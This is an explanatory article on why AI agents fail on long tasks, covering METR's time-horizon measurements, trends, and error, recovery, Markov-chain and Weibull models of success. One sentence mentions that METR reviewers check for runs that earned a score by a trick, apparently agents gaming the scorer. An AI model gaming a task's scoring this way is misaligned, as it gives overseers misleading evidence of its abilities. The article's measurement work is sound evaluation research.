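# Why AI Models Succeed or Fail on Long Tasks, and What Drives Their Improvement

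## Long tasks, time horizons and the competing explanations of failure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also work as agents, which take one action after another on a computer towards a user's goal until they submit a result. Agents complete short jobs more reliably than long ones. A model that nearly always picks the right file out of a folder may fail half the time at writing a script that takes a programmer an hour, and almost always at a project that takes a week. The length of job that agents can manage has grown from a few seconds in 2019 to more than a working day in 2026. Researchers have tried to explain both this growth and the lower reliability on long jobs by separating factors such as the chance of an error at each step, the chance of repairing it, and the difficulty of the task itself.

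Most of the measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its method, and most later work either builds on that paper's data or challenges the paper.

### How an agent attempts a task

A typical METR task consists of written instructions, some starting material (code, data, documentation) and a program that scores the result. The model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The basic scaffold in the 2025 paper let the model issue commands in Python and in Bash, a language for controlling a computer by typed instructions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output and the record of its earlier steps before writing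 the next command. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches its limit on time or tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A long task can take many rounds, and earlier mistakes stay in the record that the model reads.

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each an eight-hour job. METR wrote the other 66, the "software atomic actions", to cover single steps of under a minute, since the earliest models could do nothing longer. Some examples from the paper:

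| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four file names belongs to a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, inferring the rules from example files |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a trading simulator for graphics processors, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

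Kwa and colleagues scored every run as a success or a failure. They converted graded scores using a threshold set at human performance, so an agent that gets most of the way through a RE-Bench problem usually counts as having failed. These scores don't distinguish an agent that made a single bad decision in hour seven from one that was completely confused from the first minute. METR now has each model attempt the same task six times independently, and reviewers look for runs that earned the score by a trick instead of by doing the work.

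### Human time

Task length is usually measured in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. To find it, METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the agents, with bonuses for succeeding and for being quicker than others. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of their *n* times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's David Rein explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that some people take far longer than others and METR does not want them to dominate the figure. Where a task has no usable human attempt, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time that someone took while checking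 the task for faults. The RE-Bench problems count as eight hours each because the people who attempted them were told to get the best score they could in that time.

Leaving out the failures discards evidence, because a competent person's failed attempt is some indication that a task is hard, and only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Rein suggested that survival analysis, which medical researchers use to handle patients who leave a trial early, could use that evidence, though it would need more people per task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) has since reworked METR's data to include the failed attempts. The models' estimated abilities rose by 28 to 47%, but the estimated rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every variation. Human time is therefore a fairly imprecise measure of a given model's ability and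 a more reliable measure of how fast models improve, unless some bias grows with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such a bias by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks, but could not test this with the available data.

METR's human times describe how long tasks take a capable newcomer to a project. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An eight-hour task in METR's collection may therefore take an hour for someone who already knows the project.

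In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, raised a deeper difficulty. He pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do it as people who can multiply two-digit numbers take to multiply them, yet the equation seems harder. Tasks that take people the same time can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires, but conceded that this was speculative. Such differences in difficulty are called heterogeneity, and much of the later statistical argument depends on them.

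### From success rates to a time horizon

With a human time for each task and a record of successes and failures for each model, METR fits a success curve: the model's probability of success plotted against human time, across many tasks. The curve has the form

logit *p* = α − β · log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are two numbers fitted separately for each model. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is likelier. Taking log₂(*t*) means that each doubling of task length lowers the logit by the same amount, β. Kwa and colleagues write the curve with the horizon itself as a parameter, *p* = σ((log *h* − log *t*) · β), where σ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability. With logarithms to base 2, setting α = β · log₂(*h*)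 turns one version into the other.

The time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches a given success rate. For 50% the logit is zero, so log₂(*t*) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). For 80% the logit is ln 4, about 1.39, so log₂(*t*) = (α − 1.39)/β, which always gives a shorter horizon. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, and they are closer together when the curve is steeper.

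Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. This fourfold gap implies a β of roughly 0.7, meaning the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The curve predicts success on about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour ones. Extrapolating it gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially.

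The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the time an agent can keep working by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A large amount of work doesn't necessarily make a task long. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another. METR's example is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers what has already failed.

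### The trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizons of the best models released between 2019 and early 2025 grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizons were several times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate.

METR's next version, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. METR reported that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. On the old tasks, the figures had been 165 and 109 days. Much the same models appeared to improve faster on the new tasks because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more,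 and METR had timed people on just five of those.

The best models have since reached the long end of the task range, where there are few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left little to bound the estimate from above. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!), and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Estimates at this length also depend more on how the statistical model is fitted. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in that model cut the horizons of recent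 AI models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that were more open-ended. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

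### What a decomposition asks

A model's time horizon can double for different reasons. The model may be making fewer errors per step, repairing more of them, or drawing on newly learned knowledge that a batch of the longer tasks happened to need. Similarly, a 50% success rate could mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR found a mixture for GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon: the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varying results on the rest. The purpose of a decomposition is to identify which underlying quantity is changing and how much of the curve comes from the choice of tasks.

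Forecasts based on time horizons depend on how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models' underlying ability improved at a steady rate, their horizons would grow quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and more slowly after it. A forecaster who fitted a doubling time to the fast period would predict a 5-hour horizon too early.

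Forecasts of how long a task AI models can complete depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours at the end of 2025. If that length doubles every 196 days, the long-run rate in METR's updated data for 2019 to 2025, it reaches 18 hours after a year. It reaches 35 hours if the doubling time is 131 days, and 86 hours if it is 89 days. Early in 2026, a METR staff member choosing between these rates forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, and soon afterwards published a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

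### Five explanations

People do worse on long tasks than on short ones, but models' performance seems to drop more. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a 2026 post by a contributor to the time-horizon paper, suggests that this is because developers probably train models on more short tasks than long ones, since short tasks are easier to make and each takes less computing power. Even if that is correct, it doesn't explain what goes wrong when a trained model attempts a long task. The post offers five hypotheses about this, which are compatible with one another and which the author regards as candidates for testing.

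The first explanation is that long tasks need judgment. A one-minute programming job might be a single short function, which is easy to specify and check. An eight-hour job involves design choices that are harder to score, and a month-long one may involve talking to the people who want the software and writing code that others can maintain. METR scores even its long tasks automatically, but many of them require elaborate software or a series of improving experiments, where taste helps. If models have less taste than people of similar technical skill, they will fall behind as tasks get longer, but only because longer tasks require more judgment.

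The need for narrow expertise could produce the same pattern. METR excludes tasks that split easily into short independent pieces, and the long tasks that remain often require specialised know-how that is hard to look up. In the AXRP interview, Rein described one in which the agent must find two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. Success depends largely on knowing the published attacks and how to adapt them. According to the post, this probably doesn't explain much of METR's results, given how much models know about these fields, but it might explain more of their failures on large tasks elsewhere.

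The remaining hypotheses attribute failure to the length of the task. The most popular is that failures are random: longer tasks take more steps, and each step adds a small risk of a fatal error. In the simplest form of this hypothesis, which the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed, the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far) stays constant throughout the task. The author is sure that random failure is part of the explanation but warns against assuming that an agent's steps are proportional to human time. A simple version also does not easily explain why the same model has very different time horizons in different fields.

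Long tasks may also take models outside the conditions of their training. A model first learns to predict text, little of which consists of long stretches of a model's own output. It later practises on automatically checked tasks, which are probably far shorter than a 16-hour project that runs to tens of millions of tokens. Deep into such a project, the model may simply be less competent because the conditions are unfamiliar. It may also suffer from self-conditioning, in which its earlier errors in the context make further errors more likely, because it has learned to continue a text in keeping with what came before. A reader who commented on the post wondered whether training ever rewards a model for noticing and correcting a mistake. If it seldom does, models have had little chance to learn recovery, the skill of catching and undoing an error before it ruins the task.

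The last hypothesis, which the author thinks people neglect, is that models manage time and resources poorly. A model can write a five-minute script with little planning, but getting the best result out of eight hours of machine-learning experiments requires deciding how to spend the remaining time and computing power, and when to give up on an idea. Models are bad at judging how long their own work takes, and they often persist too long with a failing approach.

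## How step errors and recovery determine success on a long task

Random failure is the easiest of these explanations to quantify. Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a hundred-step task 37% of the time.

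Setting *p*ⁿ equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the horizon, measured in steps:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Each additional nine in step accuracy, *p*, multiplies the horizon by about ten because it cuts the error rate, 1 − *p*, to a tenth. When errors are rare, ln(*p*) is very close to −(1 − *p*), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% removes half of the errors and takes the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Raising it from 90% to 90.5% removes only a twentieth of the errors, and the horizon stays at about seven steps.

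Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this arithmetic to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Each step must be 50% accurate for a horizon of one step, 71% for two, 84% for four, 92% for eight and 99.93% for 1,024. Doubling the horizon again takes only another 0.03 points, which a test of single steps would hardly register. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that either step accuracy or horizon length may be the measure that matters, depending on the use. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% does little for someone with a hundred separate one-step jobs, whose failures fall from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, but it raises the chance of completing a single 500-step job from almost zero to 61%.

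People have also used the same algebra to argue that language models cannot work. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, half of all outputs contain an error by about the seventieth token, and a long correct output is practically impossible. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one.

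### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, moved the model from steps to human time. Ord assumed that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines the way a radioactive substance decays:

success = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the half-life, which is the same thing as the 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

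Ord models a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them ends the attempt. The predicted chance of success on an hour-long task is the same whether it is treated as one block, six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces. Ord's model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

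A constant hazard also fixes the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after. At the 131-day doubling time that METR later reported, the four-year lag would be a little over two years. The 99% prediction is hard to check because doing so would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, according to METR's (2026) note on the limits of time horizons.

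The evidence for the model was suggestive. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter and METR's curve has two, but he ran no formal comparison and said that somebody should. The 80% horizons are somewhat shorter than the model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes instead of the predicted 19, a difference Ord attributed to noise. But the revised version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons across models, while a constant hazard predicts about three times shorter. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* describes a later reanalysis by Hamilton, which found a hazard that falls with task length but fitted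 the available data only about as well as the constant hazard did.

People's success rates departed from the constant-hazard model more clearly than the agents' did. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put them at 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at going back and fixing a subtask that went wrong. Ord also noted that pooling people of different ability could explain the result, because the combined success rate of people with different half-lives declines more slowly than any single exponential.

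### Adding recovery

Agents repair some of their errors. A coding agent that misspells a variable gets an error message when it runs the program, and can then correct the spelling. If errors occur at rate *e* per step and the agent repairs a share *r* of them, the rate of fatal errors is *e*(1 − *r*). The chance of finishing *n* steps is then (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ, and the fatal error rate replaces the error rate in the horizon formula.

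| Errors per step | Share repaired | Fatal errors per step | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| 5% | 98% | 0.1% | 693 steps |

The last three agents have identical success curves, though one of them makes fifty times as many errors as another. If an agent's horizon grows tenfold, it may be making a tenth as many errors or it may have learned to catch nine errors in ten, and pass-or-fail results aren't enough to tell which. METR's revised paper attributes the growth in horizons to better reasoning and tool use and to "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution", which is consistent with either explanation.

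This also undermines Ord's argument that the good fit of a constant hazard suggests agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. A constant error rate combined with a constant recovery rate produces a constant rate of fatal errors, and therefore the exponential shape, whether the agent repairs none of its errors or 98% of them.

Measured recovery rates lie between those extremes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents operating a computer recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors. The rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. If both models erred equally often, the formula would give the newer one a horizon 1.6 times as long. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail on long tasks less because they err often than because they fail to notice their errors and recover from them.

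Repairs take steps and don't always last, which the formula doesn't account for. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that starts agents from a point where something has already gone wrong, found that runs typically took 7 to 12 model calls where a fix was known to exist, even when the agent was given a plan. In one group of tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error later undid the correction. Repair steps can also introduce new errors. If a repair takes ten steps and 1% of steps contain an error, each repair creates 0.1 new errors on average, and the whole run becomes about 11% longer. If 10% of steps contain an error, each repair creates one new error on average, so the agent creates errors as fast as it fixes them. A weak agent therefore benefits less from trying to recover than the formula predicts.

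### Sound, damaged and failed runs

A Markov chain can represent the delay between an error and its consequences. A Markov chain is a model in which a system moves between a few states, with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in now. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a version with three states. A run starts out sound. At each step it has a probability *q* of becoming damaged, which means that it contains an error that has not yet ruined it. A damaged run has a probability *r* of returning to soundness at each step and a probability *b* of failing for good. (Here *r* is a chance per step, where in the formula above it was a share of all errors.)

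In this model, an error persists until the agent repairs it or the run fails, and the agent eventually repairs a share *r* / (*r* + *b*) of its errors. Wang and colleagues give an example in which each step of an undamaged run has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step of a damaged run has a 5% chance of causing failure. With no recovery, about a tenth of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps, and half of those are damaged. With a 25% chance of recovery at each step, the agent eventually repairs five errors in six, and about six runs in ten survive 100 steps. Recovery moves the point at which half of the runs have failed from about 44 steps to about 153, even though the agent's error rate is the same.

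The chain also separates two improvements that the simple formula combines into one recovery rate. A developer can raise *r* by helping the agent find errors sooner, or lower *b* by making errors less damaging while they last, for example by saving a copy of the work before a risky change. To repair 90% of errors, the agent needs a 45% chance of recovery per step if *b* is 5%, but only 9% if *b* is 1%.

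Miranda proposes testing LeCun's argument against a chain with no failed state, only on track and off track. Because the model can always get back on track, the chance of success levels off at *r* / (*q* + *r*) as the task gets longer, instead of falling towards zero as it would if some errors couldn't be undone. Here *q* is the chance of going off track at each step, and *r* is the chance of returning at each step after that. If *q* is 1% and *r* is 10%, success levels off at 91%.

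Wang and colleagues chose their probabilities for illustration. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, set out a method for estimating such probabilities from records of agents' runs. Their software sorts the steps of each run into types, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and treats each type as a state. It then counts how often one state follows another and how often each leads directly to success or failure. With these counts arranged in a matrix *Q* for moves between working states and a vector *R* for moves from each state to success, the probability of having succeeded within *d* steps is the entry for the starting state in

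(*I* − *Q*^*d*)(*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*

The middle term, (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹, gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. If a single working state leads to success on 5% of steps and to failure on 1%, an agent with unlimited steps succeeds in five runs out of six. Increasing *d*, the number of steps the agent may take, can only raise the chance of success in this calculation, whereas increasing *n*, the number of steps the task requires, can only lower it in *p*ⁿ. A chain fitted to one set of tasks therefore can't predict what happens on longer tasks unless they lead to failure at the same rate.

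Tran-Truong and Le include two checks of whether a Markov chain describes the runs adequately. One compares the predicted timing of successes with the actual timing. The other tests whether using the previous state as well as the current one improves the prediction. It would if an agent's past mistakes affected its later behavior in ways the current state doesn't record. In simulations with that kind of memory, the memory check detected the problem in all 15 sets of runs, and the timing check detected it in none. On seven further sets, the fitted chains predicted the probability of success to within about five percentage points on runs that weren't used to fit them. But a Markov chain had generated those runs, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists, not whether real agents behave like one.

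### What a steady doubling requires

If the fatal error rate is constant throughout a task, the horizon is 0.69 divided by that rate, so the rate must halve every seven months for the horizon to double in the same time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon corresponds to a 1.2% chance of failure per minute of human time. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later corresponds to just under 0.1%.

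Halving the hazard at every point doubles every horizon only if the hazard is constant. Ord claims that it does so for any shape of hazard in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the version of his essay published by the research organisation Forethought. But if the hazard is inversely proportional to the square root of the time elapsed, the total risk up to time *t* grows with the square root of *t*, and halving the hazard everywhere makes every horizon four times as long. If the hazard does fall as a task goes on, horizons can double even when the error rate at each point falls by less than half.

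Lower error rates and better recovery can both lengthen the horizon. If the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired each halve every 14 months, the horizon doubles every seven months. Faster growth in the horizon could therefore mean that recovery has begun to improve alongside accuracy, without either one accelerating.

The error rate would also halve steadily if developers kept fixing the most common errors first. Suppose that models have many kinds of error, each half as common as the one before, and that every new release eliminates the most common kind that remains. The total error rate then halves with each release, and if releases come at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. This could happen without any change in the model's general intelligence. Progress would speed up if each release eliminated more kinds of error, or if fixing one kind began to fix related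 kinds too.

### Growth faster than exponential

Better recovery could also make the horizon grow faster than any exponential. If the error rate stays at 1% and the recovery rate rises from 90% by two percentage points with each generation of models, the horizon grows from 693 steps to 866, 1,155, 1,733 and then 3,466. The next generation would recover from every error, so its horizon would be unlimited. The growth speeds up because each two-point gain removes a larger fraction of the remaining unrecovered errors.

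That result assumes that recovery rises by the same amount each generation. If each generation instead halves the share of errors that it fails to repair, recovery goes from 90% to 95% to 97.5%, and the horizon only doubles each time. Recovery approaches 100% in both cases. The earlier result would also follow if recovery stayed fixed and the error rate fell by equal amounts until it reached zero, so it depends on whether fatal errors can disappear altogether within a finite time.

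One argument that recovery might improve in this way comes from a reader's comment on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, part of a debate about forecasts. The reader describes work that takes months as a loop: split the task up, attempt a piece, and on failure either try again or revise the plan. The reader suggests that success on long enough tasks depends mainly on the skills for running this loop, including noticing and correcting mistakes. An agent that had mastered them would have little left to learn between a one-month project and a one-year project. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Hilton doubts that people have such general skills for projects of any length, and considers it unreasonable to give more than a small weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's measurements. One of the forecasters replied that their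 case rested on the conceptual argument, since it was hardly possible to tell exponential from faster-than-exponential growth with the data available then.

A more abstract argument is that if an AI that can do anything people can do, at any length, is possible, growth in time horizons must at some point become faster than exponential. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. METR's note on limitations calls this a good argument. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* replies that the argument assumes its conclusion, because someone who accepts the premise could equally conclude that the current trend doesn't lead to such an AI. A superintelligence might also have a finite horizon, such as a million years.

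The recovery formula supports the objection. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that any fixed rate of unrecoverable errors above zero drives the chance of success toward zero as tasks get longer. On this view, how the horizon grows depends on why long tasks are hard. If models fail because they cannot find a difficult solution, greater intelligence could make many long tasks solvable at once, and the horizon would rise sharply until chance errors became the limit. If chance errors are already the limit, we should expect ordinary exponential growth. METR's eight-hour tasks have more steps than its three-second ones and are also harder, so its trend reflects both length and difficulty.

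An infinite horizon is easier to reach under the definition proposed in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which compares a model's success rate with people's on tasks of the same length instead of with a fixed 50%. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a model whose fatal error rate dropped below theirs would beat them at every length. Its horizon by this measure would then be infinite, even though it still made fatal errors.

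Forecasts are very sensitive to this choice. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a forecasting model with a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to METR's note, changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

### Testing the assumptions

In the model, every step has the same chance of success, but real steps vary a great deal. This makes little difference to the calculation for a single task, because the chance of success is still the product of the chances at each step. However, a task with 68 trivial steps and one that the agent gets right half the time has the same overall chance as a task with 69 steps at 99%, and they need different fixes. Extra care on the trivial steps won't help with the first task, and neither will retrying if the agent gets the hard step wrong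 in the same way every time.

Hilton's rival to Ord's model treats a task as being as hard as its hardest subtask. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. In the model, the task's difficulty is the highest of *n* random draws, and the agent's ability is the highest of *m* draws from the same distribution. All *m* + *n* draws are equally likely to be the highest overall, so the agent succeeds with probability *m* / (*m* + *n*). An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks therefore succeeds on a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is the ratio Kwa and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hilton claims only that this model explains the data about as well as Ord's. The two models differ most on tasks far beyond the horizon. At eight times the 50% horizon, Hilton's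 gives a success rate of 11% and Ord's gives 0.4%.

If step errors are not independent, an agent can succeed more or less often than independence would predict. Suppose an agent makes errors at 1% of steps on average, but all of them occur in a tenth of its runs, perhaps because it misread the instructions. It would complete about 90% of 69-step tasks, compared with 50% if errors were independent. Errors can also make further errors more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found when they planted mistakes in models' earlier output. This makes no difference in the simplest model, where the first error ends the run, but when recovery is possible, an agent that gets worse after an error is less likely to repair it.

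*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested whether failures in a chain of tasks are independent by joining short software tasks into chains of up to 20. The agents also attempted each task alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If failures were independent, it would have had a 35% chance of completing 20 in a row, but it completed 72.7% of the 20-task chains. Across the models tested, the prediction from independence was almost exactly right for chains of two and 33 percentage points too low for chains of 20. GPT-5.5's result would be expected if about 70% of its single-task failures did no harm in a chain. Some of the gap may be genuine competence, but part of it comes from the scoring, which covers only the final answer and the earlier results that later tasks depend on.

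Another assumption is that every step is necessary, which depends partly on that scoring rule. Many real tasks can be completed despite some errors or by another route. The pass mark also matters. If a job has 100 parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it has practically no chance of a perfect result, but it passes more than 99% of the time if 80 correct parts are enough. Errors in such a job add up without compounding, and a longer version with the same 80% pass mark would be no harder to pass.

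The last assumption links steps to human time. An agent's own step count is a poor guide to human time because failure adds steps. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty. They describe a run of 98 actions in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. Two actions caused the failure. The agent renamed an account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else, then spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

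The theory depends on the number of chances to make a fatal error, and nobody has shown that this number rises in proportion to the time a person takes. People spend some of that time reading, waiting for programs to finish or repeating familiar operations, which may carry little risk for an agent. If a task that takes people four times as long contains only twice as many risky steps, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%. The hazard would then appear to fall as tasks get longer, even though every risky step was equally dangerous.

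## Success curves and repeated runs: does the risk of failure change during a task?

A success curve drawn across many tasks can therefore show a falling hazard even if the risk of failure doesn't fall during any single run. This came into dispute in 2026, when the first formal survival fits to METR's data showed a falling hazard. Their author and Ord both took it as a fact about how agents behave.

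### Hamilton's Weibull curves

Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, replaced Ord's constant hazard with one that can rise or fall. He used the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* / *s*)^κ)

*S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task with human time *t*. The scale *s* is the human time at which the agent succeeds 37% of the time, and κ sets the curve's shape. When κ = 1, the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard falls as *t* increases if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1), which is a drop of about a quarter when κ = 0.6.

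The paradox in Hamilton's title comes from cancer research. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger models likewise become more robust the longer they work.

In Hamilton's fits, κ was below 1 for every model and for people. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while models have a higher rate of random failure throughout.

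The scale parameter differed by orders of magnitude between older models and newer, larger ones, but κ showed no clear relation to a model's size or accuracy. When Hamilton reran the analysis on METR's newer data in February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had about the same scale parameter as people, but people still had a lower κ. If κ stays constant across models, every horizon grows at the same rate, whichever success rate defines it. That fits METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons double at nearly the same pace. A constant κ would also make progress a little easier to explain, since at κ = 0.6 the horizon doubles when the hazard falls by only about a third at each point in the task.

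Hamilton was cautious about these results because he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, and the older models failed so early that their fits were poor. He also pointed out that human time and difficulty are almost impossible to tell apart in METR's tasks, so he wrote of "task time/difficulty" instead of time alone. The Weibull curve did not fit any better than METR's own. On a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the Weibull did better for seven models and METR's curve did better for seven others. An analysis that pooled the models gave METR's curve a slight edge.

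### What a falling hazard would mean for short and long tasks

Within weeks, Ord changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he dropped his half-life model's assumption of a constant hazard. He was persuaded because κ, the new curve's extra parameter, was significantly below 1 for every model, which means that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter to a curve never makes its best fit worse.

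The shape of the curve matters in practice at its two ends. Suppose several agents have the same 50% horizon of one hour but differently shaped curves. The last row of this table uses METR's log-logistic curve, with odds of success that halve each time the task doubles in length.

| Curve | Success on 7.5-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 92% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
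| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 82% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 73% | 22% | 0.04 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 89% | 11% | 36 seconds |

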